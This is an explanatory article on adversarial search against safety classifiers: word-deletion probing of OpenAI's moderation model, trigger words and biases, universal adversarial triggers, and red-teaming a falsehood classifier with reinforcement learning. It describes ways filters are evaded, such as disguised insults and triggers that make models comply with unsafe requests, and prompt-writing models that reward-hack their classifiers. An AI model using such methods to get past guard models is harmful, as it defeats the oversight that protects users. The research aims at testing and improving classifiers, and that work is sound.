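# Adversarial search as a test of how safety classifiers generalize

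## What a search against a classifier can and cannot show

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text for some kind of harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The harm may be toxicity, falsehood or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. AI companies use them to check a language model's inputs or outputs, and a classifier used this way is called a guard model. Adversarial search is any procedure, automatic or human, that uses a classifier's scores to find inputs that affect those scores in a chosen way. Attackers use it to get past filters, and researchers use it to learn what a classifier responds to in text unlike its training data.

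Each text x has a true label y, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier gives the text a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score is at or above a threshold t chosen by whoever runs the classifier. A comment that scores 0.62 is flagged when t is 0.5 but not when t is 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. To train the classifier, people label a large number of texts, and the classifier is adjusted until its scores agree with the labels. Developers hold back some of the labelled texts from training and report the classifier's accuracy on those.

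A classifier's test accuracy is an average over texts from the same source as its training data, and models that follow very different rules can have the same accuracy. Suppose that every threat in a dataset contains a swear word and no harmless comment does. A model that detects swearing and a model that detects threats will both score perfectly on the test set. They differ on a politely worded threat and on a cheerful obscenity, but the test set contains neither. Such differences occur in practice. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested safety judges, which are models that decide whether another model's output is harmful, and found that small changes, such as to the output's style, raised the share of harmful texts that a judge missed by up to 0.24 on the same dataset.

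### Four outcomes and two directions

Crossing the classifier's verdict with the true label gives four outcomes.

| | Flagged: f(x) ≥ t | Passed: f(x) < t |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful: y = 1** | True positive | False negative |
| **Harmless: y = 0** | False positive | True negative |

A classifier extrapolates correctly when it gives the right verdict on a kind of harm that was absent or nearly absent from its training data. This is a special case of the true positive, and recognising it requires knowledge of the training data. A blind spot is a kind of harmful input that the classifier scores as safe, which is a false negative. A spurious trigger is a harmless feature, such as a word or symbol, that raises the harm score. It produces false positives, but it can also produce true positives for the wrong reason, as when a threat scores high because it contains a swear word. Comparing the scores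 of a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the suspect feature, can show whether that feature is responsible for the high score.

Upward search looks for inputs that the classifier scores as harmful, so everything it returns lies in the left-hand column. Each result may be a correct extrapolation or a spurious trigger, and the score alone does not show which. Downward search looks for harmful inputs that the classifier scores as safe, usually by editing a text known to be harmful until its score drops. If the edited text is still harmful, the search has found a blind spot; otherwise, the result is a true negative.

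### Ways of searching

The simplest procedure is to delete words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) estimated how far a model's confidence would fall without each word, removed the word that mattered least, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. When they reduced a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human readers scored about 81 out of 100 on the full questions in that dataset and 32 on the reduced ones. Deletion needs only the model's scores, so it is practical on a deployed moderation model such as OpenAI's.

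Substitution swaps words for near-synonyms or alternative spellings and keeps the swaps that move the score most. It suits downward search because a good substitute preserves the meaning, and therefore the true label.

Gradient methods require access to the model's internals. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest. With an image, the search can adjust the pixels slightly in that direction. There is nothing halfway between two words, so with text the search uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements and then tries them.

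A searcher can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the inputs. The model generates candidate texts, the classifier's score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. The model may learn to write texts that score high but contain nothing harmful, which is a form of reward hacking.

Rewriting with a language model involves no training. The model rewrites a text, receives the score or the target's response, and revises the text over several rounds. The results tend to be fluent, so people can judge them.

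People can also search by hand, using tools that show the classifier's score changing as they type and sometimes highlight the words that influence it. They bring knowledge of slang, politics and evasion that an automatic procedure lacks, but they are slow and expensive.

Most of these procedures approximate one mathematical problem. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, described it under the name activation maximization: find the input that gives the strongest response for a chosen class, minus a penalty for implausible input. In its plainest form the searcher maximizes

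log f(x) − λ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input's numerical values and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On photographs this yields mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns. The network responds to them strongly, though they look like nothing in particular. A better penalty uses a model p(x) of how probable an input is in real data:

log f(x) + λ log p(x)

When λ is 1, Bayes' rule implies that this sum equals log p(x | harmful) plus a constant, where p(x | harmful) is the probability of the text among harmful texts as the classifier defines them. The search then returns the most probable text in that class.

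Such a term is even more necessary for text than for images. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty pieces, and almost all of them are gibberish. No one labelled gibberish during training, so the classifier's scores on it are arbitrary, and some will be high. An unconstrained search finds these high-scoring strings. They fit none of the four outcomes because they have no true label: no reader can say whether a meaningless string is harmful.

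The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. Between a text that scores 0.90 and one that scores 0.99, log f(x) differs by about 0.1. If one text is ten billion times as probable as the other, log p(x) differs by 23. At full weight, plausibility therefore far outweighs the score, and the search returns ordinary sentences. Montavon and colleagues warned that an overfitted model of plausibility can hide the failures a tester is looking for, while a weak one lets the search drift far from real data. For validation, they preferred a model that is slightly too weak.

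Even a well-chosen maximum is a single point, and it may be a poor guide to a model's general behaviour. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained an image network so that entirely different pictures most strongly activated the units in one layer, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They altered internal units and left the final class scores alone, so the result does not carry over directly to f(x).

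### Rare failures and false alarms

Search earns its place because random testing misses rare failures. Take a failure that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs, and a test of 10,000 inputs chosen at random. The chance that the test contains no instance of it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

so about nine such tests in ten would come back clean. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the failure once would need roughly 300,000 inputs. A service that handles a million messages a day would meanwhile meet it about ten times daily. A guided search might find it within an hour.

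But the search would leave the figure of 1 in 100,000 unknown. It chooses inputs by their scores, so the share of them that are failures depends on how good the search is. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, which is finding any input that makes the system fail, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Adversarial search is falsification. It also tends to settle on one failure, such as the most severe, without exploring the rest, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box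 Systems* (2023) points out that a method built to estimate the probability also finds individual failures. But such a method requires an estimate of how likely each input is in use, which is hard to supply for messages from people who are trying to evade a filter.

The other trap is the false alarm. Imagine 1,000,000 candidate texts of which 100 are harmful. A classifier flags 90 of the 100, and it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Of its 1,090 flags, 90 are right:

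90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

The same classifier is correct on 99.9% of all the candidates. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, nearly all of its flags would be correct. The only difference is that harmful texts are rarer among the candidates. An upward search that generates thousands of texts and keeps the flagged ones has the same problem, and possibly a worse one, since it may learn to produce false alarms.

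*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the effect on attacks against language models. The researchers collected human labels for more than 6,000 responses from four open models and compared them with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On one model's responses, one judge had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance of ranking a harmful response above a harmless one, depending on the attack. Random guessing would give 0.50. One attack generated up to 10,000 varied attempts per request and kept whatever a judge flagged. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful method, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The human labellers only saw responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the near-chance results describe the judges' accuracy on the kind of responses a search selects, not on model output in general.

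Adversarial search finds failures but does not measure how often they occur. Each apparent failure also needs an independent label, a judgement made without using the classifier under test. A second classifier is a poor substitute for a human reader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several types of request on which automated judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. The labellers also need a definition of harm. In that study they rated whether a response complied with a harmful request, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful, whereas a team concerned with real-world damage would have labelled it differently.

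### Features of the data and quirks of the model

Confirming a failure with a label does not show what caused it. Much of the theory about causes concerns adversarial examples in image recognition, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but the model classifies them differently. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label, whereas researchers had mostly regarded the examples as aberrations.

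They define a feature as a function φ(x) that assigns a number to each input, with labels y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) over the data is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts well on ordinary data, but a tiny perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

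The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, the researchers picked a wrong class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the new dataset looks entirely mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they had mapped each class to one fixed wrong class, so that everything visible in the images pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The invisible perturbations must have carried information about the classes that holds for real photographs.

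The result has held up, with qualifications. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in the version with random classes. The version with fixed classes guards against that. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different kind of adversarial example by requiring that each one fool one network and leave ten sister networks unaffected. These fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples from the usual attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. Training on them taught a network nothing about real photographs. Nakkiran wrote that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that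 they had never meant to rule out bugs and had claimed that fixing them would not be enough.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the construction with methods that learn from images without labels. In the worst case across four training methods on CIFAR-10, robust features gave 0.79 of the accuracy that ordinary images would give, and non-robust features gave 0.31. The paper concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original experiment, getting 62.0% and 33.4% for the two headline figures, and then sorted adversarial examples by their effect on four retrained copies of the network. Some successful examples moved the copies by less than a tenth of the normal distance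 between the two classes, which marks them as quirks of one trained model. These made up 64% of the successful examples under the weakest attack and 0.2% under an attack eight times as strong.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a rival account in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can combine many small overlaps into a large error. In toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed the network's vulnerability. In a real image network, they could show only the reverse, that training against attacks appeared to reduce the overlap. They note that no explanation is widely accepted. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which standard networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes this to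 non-robust features.

An easy way to investigate a failure in a safety classifier is to retrain the classifier from a different random start and score the same text again. If the failure persists, it probably reflects the labelled data, and if it disappears, it was probably peculiar to the first copy. The evidence for this check comes from images, where the size of a perturbation is easy to measure, so applying it to text is only a reasonable guess.

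A search against a text model can also lead back to its training data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences of words that would force a chosen prediction when added to any input. They put filler words in front of a batch of inputs, used the gradient to shortlist replacements that would make the wrong label more likely, kept the best, and repeated. Because the same words had to work on every input, a success was evidence about the model in general.

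Their clearest case was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. When the word was "nobody", a model labelled 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions. The researchers then measured how strongly each word in the dataset is linked to each label, and "nobody" had the strongest link to contradiction. They also picked three words from these measurements, without any search, and each word pushed one model's accuracy below 4%. This second test makes the diagnosis convincing because the researchers predicted the failures from the data alone.

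The method worked less well on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Some trigger words were strongly associated with the type of question, but others never appeared near the relevant answers. Triggers built from the associated words were barely better than inserting the false answer by itself, so word counts could not explain the failure. On film reviews, Wallace and colleagues had to bar words that express sentiment, because the search would otherwise have returned words like "amazing" to make a review look positive. A search for words that raise a toxicity classifier's score has the same problem with slurs. It finds them immediately, but we learn nothing from this because the classifier is right to score them as toxic.

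*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the triggers still worked on newer models, with five added tokens (words or word pieces) cutting accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a major drawback of the search, which is that it updates each token separately and so produces nonsense when triggers are longer. Later methods generate whole phrases to avoid this. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested later triggers, designed to make language models comply with unsafe requests, on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently between models. The 2019 triggers had transferred easily, but the models they were tested on had all learned from the same dataset, so a flaw in it would have affected them all.

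## OpenAI's moderation model: deleting words until the verdict changes

In 2022 OpenAI launched a free service that scores text for several kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built the classifier behind it. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and gave it eight outputs. Five score sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three score severe subtypes such as graphic violence. Under the labelling rules, neutral mentions of an ethnic or religious group are acceptable, and so are hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. A classifier that had learned only which words tend to appear in hateful text would get both wrong.

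Hateful threats made up only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI's team sampled, so at first the team could not gather enough examples from its own traffic. It started with public datasets and inherited their quirks. To find out which words the classifier was relying on, the team used input reduction, a word-deletion procedure that Feng and colleagues had introduced.

### Finding the key tokens

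At each step, the tester scores the text with each token removed in turn, then deletes the token whose removal lowers the score least. Feng and colleagues stopped when the model's answer changed, while Markov and colleagues stopped when the score fell below 0.8. The tokens that keep the score up until then are the text's key tokens.

Here is how it might go with a harmless sentence and made-up scores for hate.

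| Text | Score | Least important word |
|---|---|---|
| Our neighbour feeds two black cats | 0.91 | our |
| neighbour feeds two black cats | 0.92 | two |
| neighbour feeds black cats | 0.91 | neighbour |
| feeds black cats | 0.89 | feeds |
| black cats | 0.88 | cats |
| black | 0.84 | (an empty text scores 0.02) |

The key token is "black", which is no reason to call a sentence hateful. Replacing "black" with "grey" would create a minimal pair. If the new sentence scores 0.09, then "black" is a spurious trigger.

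Deleting words this way from a text of n words takes n queries in the first round, n − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2, or 7,260 for a text of 120 words. Feng and colleagues avoided most of these queries by estimating every word's importance at once from the gradient, and found that this shortcut picked the same words as the full search. Only OpenAI can use the shortcut on its classifier.

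Markov and colleagues applied input reduction to their training data, which shrank the average text from 722.3 characters to 15.9, or roughly two or three words. They then compared the key tokens with the verdicts of other companies' moderation services and with lists of keywords, and inferred that about 97% of the tokens were unsafe. They concluded that the classifier was using the correct feature most of the time.

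They read the remaining 3% themselves and found three problems. Irrelevant symbols often appeared in the reduced texts, and even a full stop could raise the score. Some reduced texts were still long and close to the original, which suggested that the classifier had memorised the example. The classifier also handled disguised words badly. When an insult had spaces between its letters, input reduction cut it down to the last two letters, so a meaningless fragment received the high score. Someone who disguised the same insult differently might well get it past the filter.

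### Checking the 97%

Nobody reported reading the 97%. That figure depends on the other companies' classifiers and the keyword lists being right, and they may have picked up the same shortcuts as OpenAI's model. Let p be the true share of key tokens that are unsafe, and r the share of harmless key tokens that the outside checks wrongly confirm. If the checks confirm every unsafe token, the share they confirm in total is

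q = p + (1 − p)r, which gives p = (q − r)/(1 − r)

If q is 0.97, p is 0.97 when the outside checks never make this mistake, 0.94 when they make it half the time, and 0.90 when they make it 70% of the time. The broad conclusion therefore holds even if the checks share many of the errors. The error rate is less certain, since an apparent 3% could really be 10%. Markov and colleagues gave no estimate of r.

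*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that r is well above zero. It audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries, and calculated how much each word contributed to the score of texts that a service had wrongly flagged. "Gay" was among the five biggest contributors for OpenAI on one dataset, and for Google, Microsoft and Perspective (a comment-moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw) on another. "Black" was among the top five for Perspective. If OpenAI's classifier had flagged a harmless text because of either word, one of these other services could easily have flagged it too.

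Perspective also misclassifies whole statements. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested it on short sentences, each written to isolate one ability. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% of the sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it, and 3.8% of those that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of some group deserves to die. Markov and colleagues do not name the services they used for the cross-check, but Perspective is the service they compare their classifier with elsewhere in the paper.

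Feng and colleagues had already found that agreement between models proves little about reduced texts. They used one model to shorten 150 sentence pairs by input reduction, then gave the shortened pairs to a second model with a different design. The second model made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, although people found the shortened texts close to meaningless. People split nearly evenly when asked to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words deleted at random.

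The same work explains how a text can lose its meaning while the score stays high. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying passage gave practice grounds for both teams. Deleting "Broncos", the first word removed, made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence did not drop. Ordinary training includes no unanswerable questions labelled as uncertain, so it doesn't teach a model to lower its confidence when a question becomes unanswerable. The key tokens are then whatever happened to remain after deletion continued past the point where the text made sense, and they may reveal little about why the model scored the full text as it did.

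Feng and colleagues partly fixed this by training the model to be uncertain about reduced texts. Its accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4% before, 78.0% after), and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. People's scores on the reduced questions rose from 32 to 52 out of 100. Training on texts with words deleted at random did not help. A team that wants to learn from key tokens might first train its model to be uncertain about reduced texts, but Markov and colleagues don't report doing so.

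Even a key token that everyone agrees is unsafe may be the wrong basis for a verdict. "Kill" is a violent word and would count towards the 97%, yet one of OpenAI's own training examples, correctly labelled harmless, is a warning that threatening to kill immigrants will get you jailed. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, "kill" was among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's service flagging harmless text. The 97% is therefore decent evidence that the classifier responds to words associated with harm, but weak evidence that it can distinguish a threat from a warning.

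Input reduction can also hide a trigger. If a text contains both a slur and a harmless symbol that raises the score, either one may be enough to keep the score above 0.8, in which case the search will delete the other. Because the search starts from texts with high scores, it also cannot find hateful texts that the model scores low. Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's service missed 33.2% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech, and that cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped keep the scores low.

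People could remedy the main weakness with little effort by reading a random sample of the confirmed tokens in their original texts. If they read 300 and found every one justified, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all confirmed tokens were mistakes.

### Tracing triggers to the training data

The team's best-documented trigger is the phrase "all immigrants", which their model could score as hateful even without any other text. They searched the training data and found 21 examples containing the phrase, 17 labelled hateful and 4 labelled safe. The examples came from HateCheck, a test that Röttger and colleagues had built by writing templates with a gap for a group's name and filling it with each of seven groups, including immigrants. Hateful sentences often generalise about a whole group, so many of the hateful templates contain "all" followed by the group's name.

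HateCheck is also 68.8% hateful. This imbalance is harmless in a test, where the sentences only have to be hard, but hazardous in training data. Almost any wording peculiar to HateCheck's templates will be associated with hate, and a model that sees that wording nowhere else has little evidence against the association. Other datasets have a similar imbalance. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing neutral names for minority groups were labeled hateful.

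The count of 17 in 21 makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it, and Markov and colleagues wrote only that it was "possibly" the cause. A model does not necessarily use a correlation that exists in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic procedure that tests whether a correlation exists and, separately, whether the classifier uses it. A language model proposes surface features, such as the presence of a certain word, as rules that a computer can run. Statistical tests select the features that correlate with a particular label and confirm them on a second portion of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each feature while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's score changes.

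They tried ten features on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on the same sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews, their procedure found features that correlated with the labels but none that the classifier used. A comparable test of "all immigrants" would compare its score with the scores for "immigrants" and "all electricians", to show whether the trigger was "all", the name of the group or the combination.

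People testing inputs by hand before a release found two more triggers. The first was the "#" symbol, which raised the hate score. Many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up entirely of short tweets, where hashtags are common, so the model had probably learned to associate "#" with hateful sources. The second was "black", which raised the scores for both hate and violence. The model should flag a sentence about hating black people, but it also flagged one about hating black cats. An earlier version had scored the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. Detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a language model, also have trigger words.

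### Repair with contrasting sentences

To correct these errors, Markov and colleagues wrote templates that tended to produce hateful verdicts, such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled in the subject with the name of a demographic group to make a hateful example, and with an object such as "black blanket" to make a harmless one. In effect, they trained the model on minimal pairs. The insult appears in both sentences and the word "black" can too, so neither predicts the label by itself, and the model has to learn that hate requires an insult aimed at a group of people.

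They measured the result with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The classifier in the earlier false-alarm example had a precision of 8% and a recall of 90%. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful texts in the test. This makes AUPRC a stricter measure than accuracy when harm is rare.

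After the team added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones, the AUPRC for hate on text from OpenAI's users rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They credited the contrast between subjects. Their other results complicate that explanation. They also trained each version with domain adversarial training, a technique that pushes a model to represent public text and user text in the same way. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with retraining on attacks.)

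| Training data | Hate, ordinary training | Hate, domain adversarial | Graphic violence, ordinary training | Graphic violence, domain adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.453 |
| + 69,000 synthetic | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.093 | 0.507 |
| + 60,000 from users | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

The synthetic examples slightly lowered the score for hate with domain adversarial training, and nearly halved the score for graphic violence with ordinary training. They also raised the score for sexual content involving minors from 0.592 to 0.779. Sentences about selfish people and blankets are unlikely to explain that gain, so the 69,000 examples probably included other material. The team did not report a run with the contrasting templates alone. They also did not publish scores for pairs like the black cats before and after the repair, which would have measured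 the bias directly. The largest gain for hate came later, from 60,000 labelled examples of real user text.

Label quality also mattered. In a separate experiment, the team used a language model to generate twice as many examples as its labelled dataset contained. They labelled an example harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text, regardless of what the model wrote. Adding these examples made the classifier worse, and the team suspected that wrong labels were the cause. Because generated text made up two thirds of the combined data, mislabelling one generated example in ten would have made about 7% of all the labels wrong. Earlier studies had found such data helpful, but many of them had started with only a handful of real labels. When OpenAI's team generated texts for rare categories and had people label them, performance improved.

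The repair was incomplete. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the score for sexual content. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that named minority groups and replaced only the names with those of majority groups. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased of the five, which suggests that its efforts had some effect. But on every service, terms for LGBTQIA+ people still received higher hate scores than their majority counterparts.

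### The moderation tools of 2025 and 2026

The audit ended in August 2024, and a month later OpenAI replaced the model with omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a 42% improvement on a test in 40 languages. Omni-moderation is still the moderation service's current model and covers 13 categories. Developers can now request its scores together with a language model's reply. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals and not to block text automatically.

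The fullest recent account of the model is OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026). It reports an AUPRC of 0.875 for violence on the public test set that OpenAI released with the original paper, up from 0.737 for the first model. The figure for hate is 0.790, compared with 0.797 originally. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has since revised its categories, but there is no sign of progress on hate in English-language public text. The section on bias repeats the account of the contrasting templates and the rise from 0.417 to 0.551, which it attributes to "an earlier version of the model", and includes no key-token analysis of the current model.

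OpenAI also has classifiers that read a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text violates it. A conventional classifier has to infer its labellers' rules from examples, which is how "all immigrants" could become a sign of hate. The open models in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take the written policy directly, and OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers like those in the moderation service first select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. This second stage can overturn a false alarm caused by a trigger word, but it can't catch harmful text that the first stage failed to select.

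OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the new models an F1 score of 82.9% on the 2022 test set (F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold). It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Its bias test covers the models' answers to questions in a chat, a use that OpenAI advises against, but not their verdicts on content. Changing one word and comparing the verdicts would still be a worthwhile way to learn why the models flagged something, even though developers can read the models' reasoning, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy.

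In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its newest moderation classifier, which detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has a section on performance across demographic groups. For the text classifiers, OpenAI's documents since the original paper report nothing comparable to the key-token probing. Outside researchers could do some of this probing themselves, since omni-moderation provides its scores for free.

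## Classifiers of false statements: a search that arrived at political misinformation

Input reduction can only shorten texts that a tester already has, but a search can also write new ones. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to write prompts that would lead another, a version of GPT-3, to state falsehoods. They scored the results with a falsehood classifier they had built. The search ended up on American politics, a subject almost absent from the classifier's examples of falsehood. They concluded that the classifier had extrapolated correctly, but their evidence fits about as well with the classifier responding to a spurious trigger.

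### Building a classifier and searching against it

Earlier automatic searches for harmful outputs had mostly relied on a ready-made classifier. Casper and colleagues objected that a team often doesn't know beforehand what kind of harm a model will produce, so it has no suitable classifier, and that a team with one could simply use it to filter the model's outputs. Their own procedure includes building the classifier, and its three steps are called explore, establish and exploit.

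The explore step collects a varied sample of the target model's writing. GPT-3 rarely stated facts unprompted, so the researchers gave it openings such as "A weird fact:" and trained a filter to remove the sentences that looked least like factual claims. They also removed sentences that contained pronouns or didn't end in a full stop. They kept 20,000 of 80,000 sentences, chosen for variety.

In the establish step, people decide what counts as harm and label the sample. Casper and colleagues hired contractors to mark each sentence as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The contractors had to judge by what a typical adult would think, regardless of what they knew themselves. "Neither" was for opinions, obscure facts, vague statements, statements without context and ungrammatical text. Each sentence received two labels. If one was "neither" and the other was true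 or false, the sentence kept the true or false label. If one was true and the other false, the sentence became "neither". The dataset, CommonClaim, is 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. Its labels record popular belief, so the myth that camels store water in their humps counts as true. Casper and colleagues then trained five copies of a RoBERTa classifier on the labels and used them together.

The exploit step is an upward search by reinforcement learning. A small language model, GPT-2-large, writes a prompt, GPT-3 continues it, and the five classifiers score the continuation. In outline, the reward for the i-th prompt in a batch is

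rᵢ = c(yᵢ) + w · (average over j of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where yᵢ is GPT-3's continuation, c is the classifiers' confidence that it is false, eᵢ is a list of numbers representing the prompt, and w sets the weight of the second term. Two identical prompts have a cosine of 1, so a batch of copies earns nothing from that term.

Only the diversity term rewards the prompt writer for producing anything other than its single best prompt. When Casper and colleagues removed the term, the search still arrived at politics, but 61 of the 100 prompts they sampled were identical. Each repeated Donald Trump's first name several times and then added a phrase about a House Republican.

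They also tried the procedure on toxicity, with the older GPT-2-xl as the target. They used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers, trained five new classifiers on its labels, and optimised the search against those five. The existing classifier flagged less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's ordinary sentences and 31% of its responses to the search's prompts. Those prompts mostly concerned men, women, homosexuality and police officers. The search never optimised against the existing classifier directly, which partly protects the 31% figure from reward hacking. Without the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses was toxic.

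### Three classifiers of falsehood

For the search against GPT-3, Casper and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining labels. They trained one classifier on the contractors' labels for 20,000 sentences and another on ChatGPT's labels for the same sentences. ChatGPT agreed with the contractors on 54% of the sentences, compared with about 39% expected by chance given how often each used each label. Of the sentences that the contractors had labelled false, ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter false.

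The remaining classifier was trained on CREAK, an existing dataset. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built it by paying crowdworkers to write about 13,000 claims on subjects with Wikipedia pages, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick. Each claim has one of two labels, true or false.

Casper and colleagues ran the search twice against each classifier.

| Source of labels | Validation accuracy | Flagged as false before the search | Flagged after | What the two runs found |
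|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim, people | true 90%, false 44%, neither 19% | 30% | 74% | US politics in both |
| CommonClaim, ChatGPT | true 87%, false 63%, neither 58% | 17% | 76% | sexual violence; strings resembling computer code |
| CREAK | true 78%, false 75% | 61% | 95% | abuse; violent crime |

All three searches succeeded according to their classifiers, but the CREAK and ChatGPT searches had clearly hacked the reward. Their results were abusive, violent or meaningless and showed no tendency to be false. The search against the classifier trained on human labels produced prompts about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. GPT-3's continuations were often garbled, but some contained political misinformation.

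The CREAK classifier was unreliable before the search began. It flagged 61% of GPT-3's ordinary sentences, although people had labelled only 22% of them false. Even if it caught every false sentence, nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. Onoe and colleagues had found that a RoBERTa model could classify CREAK's claims with 67.3% accuracy after they deleted the names of the people and things the claims were about, compared with 80.3% for the full claims and 51.6% for always choosing the more common label. Much of what a classifier learns from CREAK is therefore about wording. For example, "not" and "only" are more common in its false claims, and "and" and "many" are more common in its true ones.

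### The argument from missing politics

To explain the political results, Casper and colleagues looked through the about 4,400 training sentences labelled false. They found none about Republicans or Congress, one about Democrats, one about Obama, and one about Vladimir Putin being pulled over for speeding. The classifier could hardly have learned to associate political names with falsehood from so few examples. They inferred that it had generalised, and that it flagged GPT-3's continuations because many of them were disinformation.

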